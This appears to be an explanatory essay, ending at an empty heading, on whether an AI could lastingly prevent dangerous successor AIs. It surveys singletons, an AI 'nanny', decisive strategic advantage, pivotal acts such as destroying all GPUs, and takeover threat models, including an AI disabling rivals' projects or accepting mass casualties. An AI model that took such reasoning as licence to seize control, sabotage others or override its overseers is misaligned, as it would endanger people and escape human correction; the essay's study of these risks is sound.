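# Could an AI system keep dangerous successors from ever arising? The capability it would need, how to measure it, and what would come first

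## Why would one safe AI not be enough?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human thought. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are trying to build systems that match people across most kinds of mental work, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and then systems that far exceed people, called superintelligence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of how people might lose control of AI, cites the physicist Anthony Aguirre's view that the danger lies in combining high intelligence with high autonomy (acting without a person stepping in) and high generality (working well across many fields).

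An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues what its designers or users intend, and misaligned if it pursues something else. People could still misuse an aligned AI by directing it to cause harm. Either misalignment or misuse could lead to an existential catastrophe. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), defines this as the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. The definition includes a civilisation that survives but stagnates permanently.

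Much of AI safety practice deals with one system at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular context. Even a flawless safety case would leave open what the developer's next model does, or a competitor's, or a model that the safe system helps to design. These are all successors, meaning any AI that anyone, including the safe AI itself, builds later. A safe AI may do nothing to keep dangerous successors from being built.

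### The deck of cards

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, described this difficulty as a card game in *Pivotal act*, a page on the alignment reference site Arbital. The deck holds many ordinary cards and a few aces, which stand for superintelligences. Dealing continues until it turns up a red ace (a good outcome), a black ace (a catastrophe), or some other card that stops the deal.

A chess program or a voice assistant is an ordinary card. Consumers may well prefer voice assistants to general AI, and companies may well build the assistants first, but the research continues and the aces stay in the deck. Very few cards change the game. A joker that permanently kept every ace from appearing would do so, though not necessarily for the better. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would also count. A card that slowed the deal by 1% would not, and neither would one that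 moved the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, desirable as that is. (Yudkowsky's name for a step that changes the game for the better is a pivotal act.)

On this picture a safe AI is, until someone shows otherwise, an ordinary card. It may be extremely useful and still settle nothing.

Several companies are releasing new AI models in quick succession. In *AI #195*, a weekly round-up from November 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz listed new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together. The leaders are also not far ahead of other developers. David Bellamy is a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI with backing from the United Arab Emirates. He puts its model about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Public Radio East's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). He is judging his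 own institute's model, so the true gap may be wider. Even if it were several times as wide, other developers would need only a few more years to build what the leaders can build safely this year, and they might not build it safely.

The metaphor of a shuffled deck leaves out the influence one AI can have on another. A safe AI could make later ones safer, for instance by doing alignment research, and many such modest gains might add up. The reply on Arbital is that one input among many rarely changes the result. This seems right about any single contribution, but less obviously right about a sustained effort by many people and systems.

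### Aligned systems in many hands

In his August 2024 essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd, who writes on alignment, argued that an aligned AGI might not end the danger from AI. He assumes that engineers solve the technical problem and considers what could happen next.

Herd expects the first aligned systems to follow the orders of the people in charge rather than act on a wider conception of the human good. He reasons that people who run AGI projects like power and somewhat prefer their own values to everyone else's. Obedience is also easier to engineer. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, he points out that developers wouldn't have to solve ethics before launch and could still tell the system to stop. In the same essay, he expects humanity to succeed at technical alignment but fail at "societal alignment". In the later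 *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he considers instruction-following harder to achieve than he once did, but more likely to be what developers aim for.

The owners of these systems then fail to stop others from building their own. Herd assumes that capability rises fairly slowly, so the first AGI has no miraculous weapon. Blocking rivals would mean breaking into their software, sabotaging their projects and then monitoring the world for new ones. This could fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the people in charge may not be willing to take that risk. A government might be willing, but the risk of escalation would be greater.

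So the technology spreads and soon includes recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs better versions of itself. Herd likens the resulting standoff to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and a single round. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although everyone would do better if nobody attacked. Because there is only one round, nobody can retaliate later. An owner could order an AI to hide, set up its own factories, improve itself there and strike when it is ready. Herd thinks the first owner to do this would probably win. On this argument, one vicious owner is enough to cause extinction or permanent dystopia.

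The risk that someone orders an attack grows with the number of owners, even if no individual owner becomes more reckless. For example, if each owner independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of ordering an attack, the chance of at least one doing so in a given year would be about 0.5% with five owners and about 2% with twenty. Herd notes that the nuclear standoff, the nearest precedent, has so far had only nine participants, and he thinks a handful of governments with superintelligent AI could survive for a time but not indefinitely.

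If whoever strikes first probably wins, then a well-meaning first owner who struck first would probably win too, and blocking rivals would be less difficult than Herd supposes. Blocking them could still be difficult if early action is feasible but bloody, because decent owners would put it off while less decent ones went ahead. Herd moved some way towards this objection two days after posting, when he added that the first groups to control AGI would probably try to block the others after all, even at considerable risk. He hopes for a global moratorium, with governments sharing the benefits of their AI widely and using that AI to enforce the ban. His argument also relies heavily on the assumption that attackers hold the advantage, which is open to dispute.

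This forecast is speculative at nearly every step, but it shows that a world can have aligned AI and still be unsafe, because the outcome also depends on how many people hold such systems and what they do with them. People in the field now discuss this more openly. In *AI #197*, from December 2026, Mowshowitz welcomed a burst of debate about what anyone would do with an aligned superintelligence. He reported that many participants had come to see that strong forces would push towards handing the future over to AI, and that the known alternatives looked even worse.

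### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Other technologies can follow the same pattern. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

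Bostrom's main illustration starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that it had required only glass, a metal object and a battery. Even if Szilard had kept quiet, other physicists would have had the same idea. A ban on glass would have left pieces of it lying around for years. Among billions of people, hundreds would have been willing to destroy a city, and all of them would have had the means.

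The hypothesis itself is precise. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom terms the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features mark that condition:

- States cannot reliably detect and intercept individuals or small groups who are preparing something that nearly everyone condemns.
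- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, above all where vital national security interests are at stake.
- Actors have the full human range of motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means anything at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or global GDP falling by more than half for over a decade. This is a lower threshold than existential catastrophe. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, and adds that nobody has reason to be confident that it is false.

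His remarks on caution are the most relevant to whether one safe AI would be enough. If a technology lets small groups cause mass destruction, one actor being more careful achieves basically nothing. If powerful actors have strong incentives to use a destructive technology, as in an arms race, it may not achieve much. Care helps more when the danger is an accident that nobody foresaw, such as a misaligned AI whose makers sincerely believe it is safe. Even then, it helps only if many careless actors don't quickly follow the careful one, or if someone has stabilised the world in the meantime. AI could plausibly present all of these dangers at once.

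Making most people more responsible would not be enough either. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that the number of such people it would take to cause a catastrophe is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, so halving how many there are would rarely prevent one.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, has said much the same about his own company's restraint. In an essay on 30 November 2026, he announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training (the longest and most expensive stage of building a model) for its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. He also called voluntary measures by individual companies insufficient and asked for legislation, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*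 (2026).

### A small risk every year

The value of a period of safety depends on what comes after it. Suppose each year carries a fixed chance *r* that some dangerous AI causes an existential catastrophe. The chance of avoiding one for *n* years is then (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 50 years without catastrophe | Chance of 100 years without catastrophe |
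|---|---|---|
| 2% throughout | 36% | 13% |
| 0.1% throughout | 95% | 90% |
| 0.1% for 10 years, then 2% | 44% | 16% |

Lasting protection changes the outlook entirely, but ten years of protection raises the chance of surviving 50 years only from 36% to 44%. It multiplies the chance of surviving any longer period by about 1.2, and that chance still falls towards zero as the period gets longer. If people use the ten years to make the world safer, and so cut the later risk from 2% a year to 0.5%, the chance of surviving 50 years rises to 81%.

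A 2% yearly risk is higher than some insiders' estimates, though not wildly so. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's systems safe, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than one in ten. Spread evenly, one in ten per decade is about 1% a year, and five decades at that rate leave a 59% chance of survival. Hubinger's figure is one person's judgement about one decade, and he did not offer it as a steady rate.

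Long-run survival does not require zero risk. According to *Survival Strategies* (2008), surviving indefinitely requires the yearly chance of survival to keep rising. If it rises fast enough, the total risk over infinitely many years equals that of only a few years at the initial level. In one of the paper's examples, the total equals 2.5 years, which would give a world that starts at a 2% yearly risk a 95% chance of surviving forever. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the same point using risk per century in his book *The Precipice*, in passages collected in the forum post *What is existential security*. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last about a hundred more centuries on average. If the risk instead falls by a tenth each century, humanity has a better than 90% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. According to the post, a constant risk is also acceptable if it is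 tiny enough, such as one in 100 trillion a year for a trillion years.

David Thorstad, also a philosopher, reaches a less encouraging conclusion from similar mathematics in *High risk, low reward*. He shows that if the risk per century stays constant, removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one additional century of human life, because the same danger returns in the next. The benefit becomes large only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. With a 20% risk per century during the dangerous period and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the period lasts two centuries, but only about a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a drop, including growing wisdom and wealth. He mentions in a footnote that AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation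 under a single entity able to manage such risks, but he considers that possibility too large a topic for his paper.

Protection against dangerous AI therefore has to last, or people have to use the time it gives them to develop a lasting replacement. A permanent block could still be a bad outcome. Bostrom counts a stable global regime that halts technological progress far short of its potential among the possible existential catastrophes.

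### Two thresholds

The protective threshold is the level of capability at which an AI, together with the people who direct it, can lastingly keep dangerous AI from arising. The harm threshold is the level at which a misaligned or misused AI could cause irreversible catastrophe. An AI could pass either threshold without passing the other, because wrecking a civilisation and protecting one are different tasks.

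Bostrom argues that even if humanity is bound to develop every possible technology, the order of arrival still matters, and that protective technologies should ideally come before the destructive ones they guard against. For AI, the central question is whether the harm threshold or the protective threshold will be reached first. If the harm threshold comes first, there will be a period in which an AI could do irreversible damage and no AI could yet keep a successor from doing it. If the protective threshold comes first, people will have a chance to prevent dangerous successors before one arises, though they could still waste it. The order may matter soon. In November 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", where a takeover is the seizure of lasting control over humanity by an AI, or by people using one. Mowshowitz quoted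 the warning in *AI #194* but cautioned that many people were revising their forecasts too sharply.

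## How has the capability to prevent dangerous AI been defined?

Writers on AI have described something close to the protective threshold since the late 1990s, usually while working on a different question. Some asked what kind of world order could avert disasters that no single country can. Others asked how far ahead of its rivals an AI would have to be, or what action would be enough. These questions lead to different standards, and an AI or a civilisation can meet one easily and fall far short of another.

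### A world with one decision-maker

In a September 1998 mailing-list message, Bostrom defined a singleton as a power that faces no external competition. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it more fully as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

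The word "singleton" covers much more than world government. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would all be singletons. Even a moral code could be one, if it required people to favour others who follow it, spread everywhere and guided behaviour closely enough. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as basic security, and be almost invisible in daily life.

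Bostrom coined a common name for these arrangements because they can all solve global coordination problems, and he gives avoiding arms races as an example. Preventing dangerous AI is partly a problem of this kind, since each developer may gain by racing ahead even if the race leaves everyone worse off.

Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. A bad one would be worse than a bad state, because it would have no neighbours to overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants. With good enough surveillance, it might also last forever. He thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. However, the concept doesn't specify how capable anyone would have to be to form one, and a careless singleton could build a dangerous AI itself.

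### A guardian for 200 years

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a machine for the job. He argued that people cannot halt technological progress, that progress lets small groups do more and more damage with less and less money and skill, and that human institutions are too slow to keep watch. The ideal solution would be a "Friendly AI", whose goals stay benign while it improves itself far beyond human intelligence. Goertzel thought nobody had any idea how to build one. So he suggested a more modest system to keep the planet under control while people worked on the harder problem. It would have:

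- intelligence "somewhat above the human level", by which he means roughly as far above people as people are above apes;
- access to powerful worldwide surveillance and control of a massive force of robots;
- fixed goals, with strong inhibitions against changing them or rapidly changing its own intelligence;
- a mandate to prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals;
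- a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand;
- a mandate to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he calls somewhat arbitrary.

His later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allows for a second type of nanny that would never give up its role. It would permanently prevent the Singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence.

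Of the early proposals, Goertzel's AI "nanny" comes closest to specifying what a protective AI must do, but it mixes intelligence, equipment and good intentions, so it is hard to tell how much of each the AI would need. Asked how the nanny would stop someone from building a machine smarter than itself, Goertzel compares it to a clever person supervising a room full of chimps. That answer works only while the nanny stays far more intelligent than those it supervises, and it isn't allowed to improve itself rapidly to maintain that lead. It would have to catch every stronger rival early. Goertzel accepts that installing the nanny would require something like a world government, either because one party imposed the system or because the most powerful governments cooperated.

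The reference entry *Nanny AI* reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two writers on AI risk, that making such a system safe would require solving most or all of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel argues that the nanny would be easier because it would not have to keep its goals intact through radical self-improvement. That does remove one very hard problem, but someone still has to specify goals for a machine that runs the world, which Goertzel himself calls a tough problem without a perfect solution.

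### A lead over everyone else

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered competition between AI projects and defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages great enough for one project to dominate the world completely. No fixed amount of intelligence guarantees such an advantage, because it depends on what the project's rivals have.

The size of the necessary lead depends on how fast AI improves. In one of Bostrom's examples, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to a system that mostly drives its own improvement, then three more to reach strong superintelligence. A rival starts six months later. When the leader finishes, the rival is still three months short of the point where its own progress would accelerate, and Bostrom thinks the leader could use that time to disable the rival's project. If the same process took decades, a six-month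 lead would mean little. For six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb and the satellite, Bostrom found that the nearest rival trailed by between one month and five years.

An actor with such an advantage may choose not to use it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to get one. It could have threatened to destroy the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme. Instead, in 1946 it proposed the Baruch plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency whose sanctions no great power could veto. Stalin rejected the plan, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. An AI that obeys cautious people might likewise be able to stop its rivals, but only with consequences its owners refuse to accept.

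Bostrom expects an AI acting for itself to hesitate less than humans would. Human conspirators have to worry that some of them will turn on the rest, a problem that a single unified agent does not have. A large enough technological lead would also make acting much less harmful, for instance if the leader could disarm everyone else without injuring anybody.

To describe what a system would need in order to gain such a lead, Bostrom lists six strategic tasks and calls outstanding skill at any of them a cognitive superpower:

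- **Intelligence amplification:** improving its own intelligence.
- **Strategising:** achieving distant goals against intelligent opposition.
- **Social manipulation:** winning human support and persuading states or organisations to act.
- **Hacking:** finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems.
- **Technology research:** inventing, for example, new military forces or surveillance systems.
- **Economic productivity:** earning money to buy influence and equipment.

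Bostrom prefers this list of six superpowers to a single score because someone could establish that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, for example, and still not know what it could do. To have a superpower in research, production or intelligence amplification, an agent must substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation in that area, and he concludes that at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time. A system with only some of the six might use them to acquire the others.

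The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, quotes his review. Bostrom attributes humanity's dominance to a modest gain in brainpower over other apes, but Davis points out that the much larger gain before it had no such effect. His objection is a good reason to list tasks, as Bostrom does, and check each one instead of inferring power from general intelligence.

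### A patient agent without opponents

In the same book, Bostrom defines a very different standard, the wise-singleton sustainability threshold. A set of capabilities exceeds this threshold if and only if a patient agent that knows about existential risks could use it to colonise and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe, provided the agent faced no intelligent opposition or competition.

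Bostrom argues that colonising the universe is a much lower bar than dominating one planet, provided the agent is unopposed. Such an agent needs only enough capability to survive and keep learning, because it can acquire the rest later. Below some minimum, such as a viable population, a species soon dies out. Slightly above the minimum, whether it dies out or grows depends on luck. Past the sustainability threshold, it will almost certainly keep gaining capability until it reaches an extremely high level. A wise singleton may need only slightly more capability to eventually colonise the universe than it needs to barely survive.

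"Wise" here means patient and alert to existential risks. It doesn't require kindness, so a prudent tyrant could pass the test as easily as a prudent democracy.

### Acts that change the outcome

Yudkowsky starts from results. Arbital defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In Yudkowsky's deck-of-cards analogy, it is a card that ends the game well or greatly improves the odds. Arbital uses the term "advanced agent" for an agent with enough cognitive capacity to cause an event that matters on that scale, for better or worse.

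Yudkowsky treats "pivotal act" as a guarded term, one that its users deliberately keep narrow because they expect other people to stretch it. Without a strict definition, people could claim that nearly any respectable project helps humanity survive. One of Arbital's examples is an untrusted AI that is allowed only to confirm that certain chosen theorems have proofs. A supporter of the project could argue that it advances mathematics, which helps alignment research. That may be true, but mathematics has many other inputs, and there is no obvious way to save the world by learning that those theorems are provable. In another example, a funder offers grants for AI safety, and applicants may propose papers on who is liable when a factory machine crushes a worker, because they know they can finish such a paper.

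"Pivotal" originally covered catastrophes too, so an AI that wiped out humanity would have counted. Researchers kept finding that they had no precise word for actions that would secure a good outcome, and by late 2021 they were using "pivotal" only for good events. Arbital now calls the bad ones "existential catastrophes" and uses "astronomically significant events" for both. The narrower definition matters when estimating how hard pivotal acts are, because wrecking the world is probably much easier and counting it would make the estimate misleading.

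People still stretch the term, for instance to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years. A six-year delay would qualify only if someone had a plan that could secure a good outcome in that time.

Some people who work on AI risk would rather drop the term. They object that it imposes a sharp division on a continuous range of actions and encourages people to look for a single heroic act. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by adding layers of defence and stopping failures from spreading, rather than through one strong intervention. AI might become safe in a similar way, through many improvements that nobody recognises as decisive at the time. Defenders of the term reply that AI is too new for such comparisons to show much, and that many vaguely helpful plans may not be enough to make AI safe.

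The critics seem right that nothing guarantees a single decisive moment. But we still need to ask whether a set of measures, taken together, would end the danger. That question is the useful part of Yudkowsky's standard, and it can apply to many small steps as well as to one large one.

### Enough power for a catastrophe

*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Kaj Sotala, 2018) defines a major strategic advantage as having enough technology and other assets to threaten the world with a catastrophe, which Sotala takes to mean serious damage worldwide and at least ten million deaths. This is a weaker condition than a decisive strategic advantage, because an AI could cause a catastrophe without ever dominating the world. For example, it could destroy humanity and perish in the attack.

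Sotala argues that an AI could become dangerous with a few "crucial capabilities", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation, while remaining mediocre at everything else. According to the chapter he was summarising, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, these could appear anywhere on the path from narrow AI to superintelligence. How much skill is dangerous depends on the world's defences. For example, the same skill at designing pathogens is less of a threat if the world is good at stopping epidemics. Sotala also notes that human intelligence is already enough in one case, because whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war.

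Ten million deaths would not by themselves be irreversible for humanity, so a major strategic advantage falls below the harm threshold. But the gap may be smaller than it looks because, as Sotala points out, a disaster on that scale could disrupt institutions and long-term planning, making a worse failure with another AI more likely.

Andrew Critch and David Krueger define a stricter concept, prepotence, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They call an AI system or technology prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that people could not stop. A prepotent system need not have human-level intelligence, and Critch and Krueger argue that AI could lead to human extinction without ever reasoning as generally as people do. They treat misalignment as a separate property. Developers might deploy a prepotent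 system without realising that it is prepotent, or they might know this but wrongly believe that the system is aligned.

### How the definitions differ

| Concept | Absolute or relative to rivals? | Ability or position? | Good by definition? | Must the effect last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | Relative: no rival within reach | Position | No, neutral | Not forever, though it might |
| AI nanny | Relative: well above people and whatever they build | Both | Yes, by design | 200 years in one version, forever in another |
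| Decisive strategic advantage | Relative | Position | No, neutral | No, a temporary lead counts |
| Cognitive superpower | Relative to the rest of civilisation | Ability | No, neutral | No |
| Wise-singleton sustainability threshold | Absolute: no opponents | Ability | No, prudent but otherwise neutral | Yes |
| Pivotal act | Neither: only the result counts | An action | Yes, since about 2021 | Yes, for a billion years |
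| Major strategic advantage | Relative to society's defences | Position | No, it measures capacity for harm | No |
| Prepotent AI | Relative to humanity | Ability, once deployed | No, neutral | Yes, people cannot stop it |

Each of these concepts differs somewhat from the protective threshold. A pivotal act has the right result, but its definition doesn't specify how capable the AI must be. A decisive strategic advantage does imply a level of capability, but its holder could waste it or use it to build something worse. A prepotent AI could overpower humanity and still face another AI as strong as itself. Even a world government might not be enough. Arbital lists a unified one with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as only a borderline case of an astronomically significant event.

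### Humanity as a wise singleton

The differences are easier to see in a single case, humanity as it is today.

According to Bostrom, humanity is comfortably above the wise-singleton sustainability threshold, even without superintelligence or any other futuristic technology. Natural dangers such as asteroid impacts are small over the relevant timescales, so a united and patient humanity could put off synthetic biology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence until it had improved its education, information technology and collective decision-making, and then thoroughly reviewed its options. Bostrom suggests that people may have passed the threshold 20,000 years ago, with stone axes and fire, although he admits that it is odd to say so of a species that had no realistic chance of uniting.

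In this scenario, the wise singleton can easily prevent dangerous AI by not building AI until it knows how to do so safely. It doesn't need a protective AI, because there is nobody else to restrain.

On most of the other definitions, humanity fails:

- It is not a singleton, because no agency stands above the states.
- It has no AI nanny. Governments have surveillance systems, but no machine oversees them all with a mandate to block dangerous technology.
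- No state or company holds a decisive strategic advantage, and none holds a superpower in Bostrom's sense, since none exceeds the rest of the world combined.
- Nobody has performed a pivotal act that ended the danger from AI. An agreement by everyone to stop might come close, but only if it held.
- Prepotence is a standard for technologies, and humanity is the yardstick. Its own effect on the Earth sets the scale of the transformation that counts.

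Major strategic advantage, the power to cause a catastrophe, is the exception because some people already have it. The leaders of several nuclear powers could each kill well over ten million people, though no one has the power to control the world.

Bostrom writes that humanity is separated from the wise singleton's future "merely" by being neither a singleton nor wise. He is right to put "merely" in quotation marks, because being able to steer the future once unopposed is different from being able to become unopposed. Extra scientists, money or computers would put humanity further above the sustainability threshold without bringing it any closer to acting as one. If those resources went to competing states, they might even drive the states further apart.

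An actor can also become unopposed and still steer badly. A reckless government, for example, might use AI to defeat every rival and then build a system that it could not control. A protective AI, together with the people who direct it, needs both abilities. It has to defeat, deter or win over the opposition that actually exists, and afterwards it has to avoid creating the danger itself.

### The protective threshold as a working definition

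An AI passes the protective threshold if it and the people who direct it could, starting from the world as it is, bring about a lasting situation in which no successor causes an irreversible catastrophe. Whether it passes depends on their resources and legal authority as well as on the AI's intelligence. The AI could later hand over to institutions or another system, provided the protection continues.

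This standard is relative, like a decisive strategic advantage, because how much capability is enough depends partly on rivals and their defences. Like a pivotal act, it requires a lasting result, but that result can come from many steps. Several powers would meet the standard if they could reliably keep dangerous AI from arising, so it does not require a singleton.

Unlike a pivotal act, the protective threshold describes only what an AI and its directors could do, not whether they would do it or whether the resulting world would be good to live in. They might decline to prevent dangerous AI, as the United States declined to enforce its nuclear monopoly. They might also use their power to impose a permanent tyranny that happened to keep out dangerous AI.

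The capability required depends on the opposition, so it can change. An AI that could protect the world this year might be unable to do so next year, after its rivals have caught up. Cooperation lowers the requirement. The more governments and companies agree to hold back, the fewer the AI has to overcome, and a united and patient humanity would not need an AI to prevent dangerous ones.

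## What would an AI have to do to keep dangerous AI from being built?

Several quite different kinds of work might produce the result that the protective threshold specifies. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to be able to halt dangerous AI on demand, governments would have to monitor and evaluate AI development and, where necessary, enforce restrictions. An AI that took on the job would have to do the same, keep doing so as the means of building AI got cheaper, and avoid causing unacceptable damage.

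### The five functions

An AI would have to find dangerous projects before it could stop them. Training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which makes such projects fairly visible to outsiders, although Barnett and Scher warn that this could change. The search would have to cover secret government programmes as well as companies, and it would have to be nearly complete, because one missed project may be enough to produce a dangerous AI.

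Once a protector knew about a project, it would still have to determine whether the project was dangerous. Barnett and Scher think the amount of computing used to train a model will probably be an inadequate proxy for danger, because better algorithms let later models do more with the same computing. A protector would therefore have to test systems or inspect how they work, and even a very good test would miss some dangerous systems and flag some harmless ones. Suppose that 10,000 projects exist, that five are dangerous, and that a test catches 99% of the dangerous ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag about 100 harmless projects and have a 5% chance of missing at least one of the five dangerous ones.

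The protector then has to stop the dangerous projects. Persuasion works only on people who are willing to listen. Law needs governments that will enforce it, and across borders it needs treaties. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen want an international deal that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Denying builders their hardware requires control over the supply of chips. Force requires nobody's consent, but whoever uses it has to be stronger than the other side and deal with the response.

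An AI would have to keep preventing dangerous systems from being built, because more and more actors would become able to build them. In his essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, and that weaker and weaker actors will follow. If every powerful actor holds back, they gain time, but he thinks the danger still arrives unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide. As an illustration, if a dangerous system took 100,000 chips today and the number halved every year, it would take about 100 chips in ten years and a single chip in seventeen. Inspectors who began with a few large data centres would eventually have to watch every office with a good computer.

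Finally, stopping people can itself be a catastrophe. Arbital requires methods that cause "only acceptable amounts of collateral damage" but sets no limit. Yudkowsky writes that he would accept an AGI that carried out the decisive task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he expects the alternative to kill everyone. Counting only people alive today, an act right at that limit means at least 500 million expected deaths. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% would expect only about 80 million deaths from doing nothing. The acceptable amount of damage therefore depends on a disputed estimate of extinction risk, and a more intelligent AI would not by itself give anyone the authority to settle the matter.

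### Destroying the hardware

Yudkowsky's usual example of a sufficient act is to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processing units on which developers train and run most advanced AI. An AGI would build microscopic machines that find and destroy the chips wherever they are. Yudkowsky does not advocate this. He thinks the machines would have to operate in such a complicated environment that aligning the AI behind them would be needlessly difficult. But he thinks every act known to be sufficient is politically unmentionable, so he uses an example he can disown when people object. He offers it as a "mild overestimate" of the power needed to keep anyone else from destroying the world in the next six months or three years.

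Under the plan, the machines destroy every GPU regardless of what its owner is doing with it, so the AI doesn't have to judge which uses are dangerous. Finding chips is simpler than finding out what people intend. But destroying them all also harms everyone else who relies on GPUs, from hospitals to film studios. The effect wouldn't last by itself, because factories could make more chips and researchers would still know how to write the algorithms. The AI would have to stand guard or strike again.

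This would take extreme ability. The AI would have to invent a new field of engineering and get it right outside the laboratory almost at once, because other people would notice repeated failed attempts to burn all GPUs. An AI with that ability could also kill everyone. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its operators maintain the properties that keep it from melting down.

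The example is closer to an upper bound on the protective threshold than a lower bound, because it describes a level of power that would stop other developers for a while even if none of them cooperated. Less power would be enough if the owners of most of the world's chips agreed to help, but the example gives little idea how much less.

### Researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

Arbital describes another route that leaves rivals alone. In the example, developers have an AI that can build molecular nanotechnology, but they have restricted it from modelling human minds in any great detail. They ask it for a device that scans brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible, and it designs one without simulating whole brains as test cases. The developers then upload 50 researchers, creating a working simulation of each person's brain, and run the uploads at 10,000 times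 normal speed.

Fifty people at that speed do 500,000 researcher-years of work in a calendar year. Each of them lives through about 27 years per day, so the team gets through a century of its own time in less than four days. Half a million ordinary researchers could put in as many researcher-years, but they would have only one year to build on each other's results, while the uploads would have 10,000. Arbital stresses this advantage because it would let the researchers spend decades or centuries on alignment without rushing, while everyone else hurried.

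Those figures describe time for thinking. Several assumptions have to hold before the time turns into progress:

- The copies are accurate, and they stay sane and cooperative through centuries of simulated life.
- Their controllers have enough computers to run them at that speed.
- The problem is one that these 50 people can solve. Arbital grants that they might fail.
- The work consists almost entirely of thought.

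The result depends mostly on the last assumption, because the outside world does not speed up with the researchers. For them, an experiment that takes a month outside would last 833 years, and a one-hour run on an ordinary computer would last almost 14 months.

If a share *f* of the work has to run at ordinary speed and the rest runs 10,000 times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*)/10,000). This follows from Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing.

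| Share of the work that runs at ordinary speed | Overall speed-up | Equivalent researcher-years per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.1% | about 909 | about 45,000 |
| 1% | about 99 | about 5,000 |
| 10% | about 10 | about 500 |

So the project loses 99% of its advantage if even 1% of alignment research depends on outside experiments. Much of today's alignment research consists of training and testing models, which suggests the share is well above 1%. A team that matched 500 or 5,000 ordinary researchers would still be formidable, but it would no longer have almost unlimited time to work before its rivals made progress.

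The uploads would not themselves find or stop anyone building dangerous AI. Their research might make it easier to judge which designs are dangerous, and it might open up one of the other routes. Meanwhile, rivals would keep working, and the advantage would shrink once they had uploads of their own. Arbital also lists a possible catastrophe from brain scanning itself, in which a scan is so detailed that researchers work out the brain's algorithms and quickly build a misaligned AI from them.

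### Enhancing human intelligence

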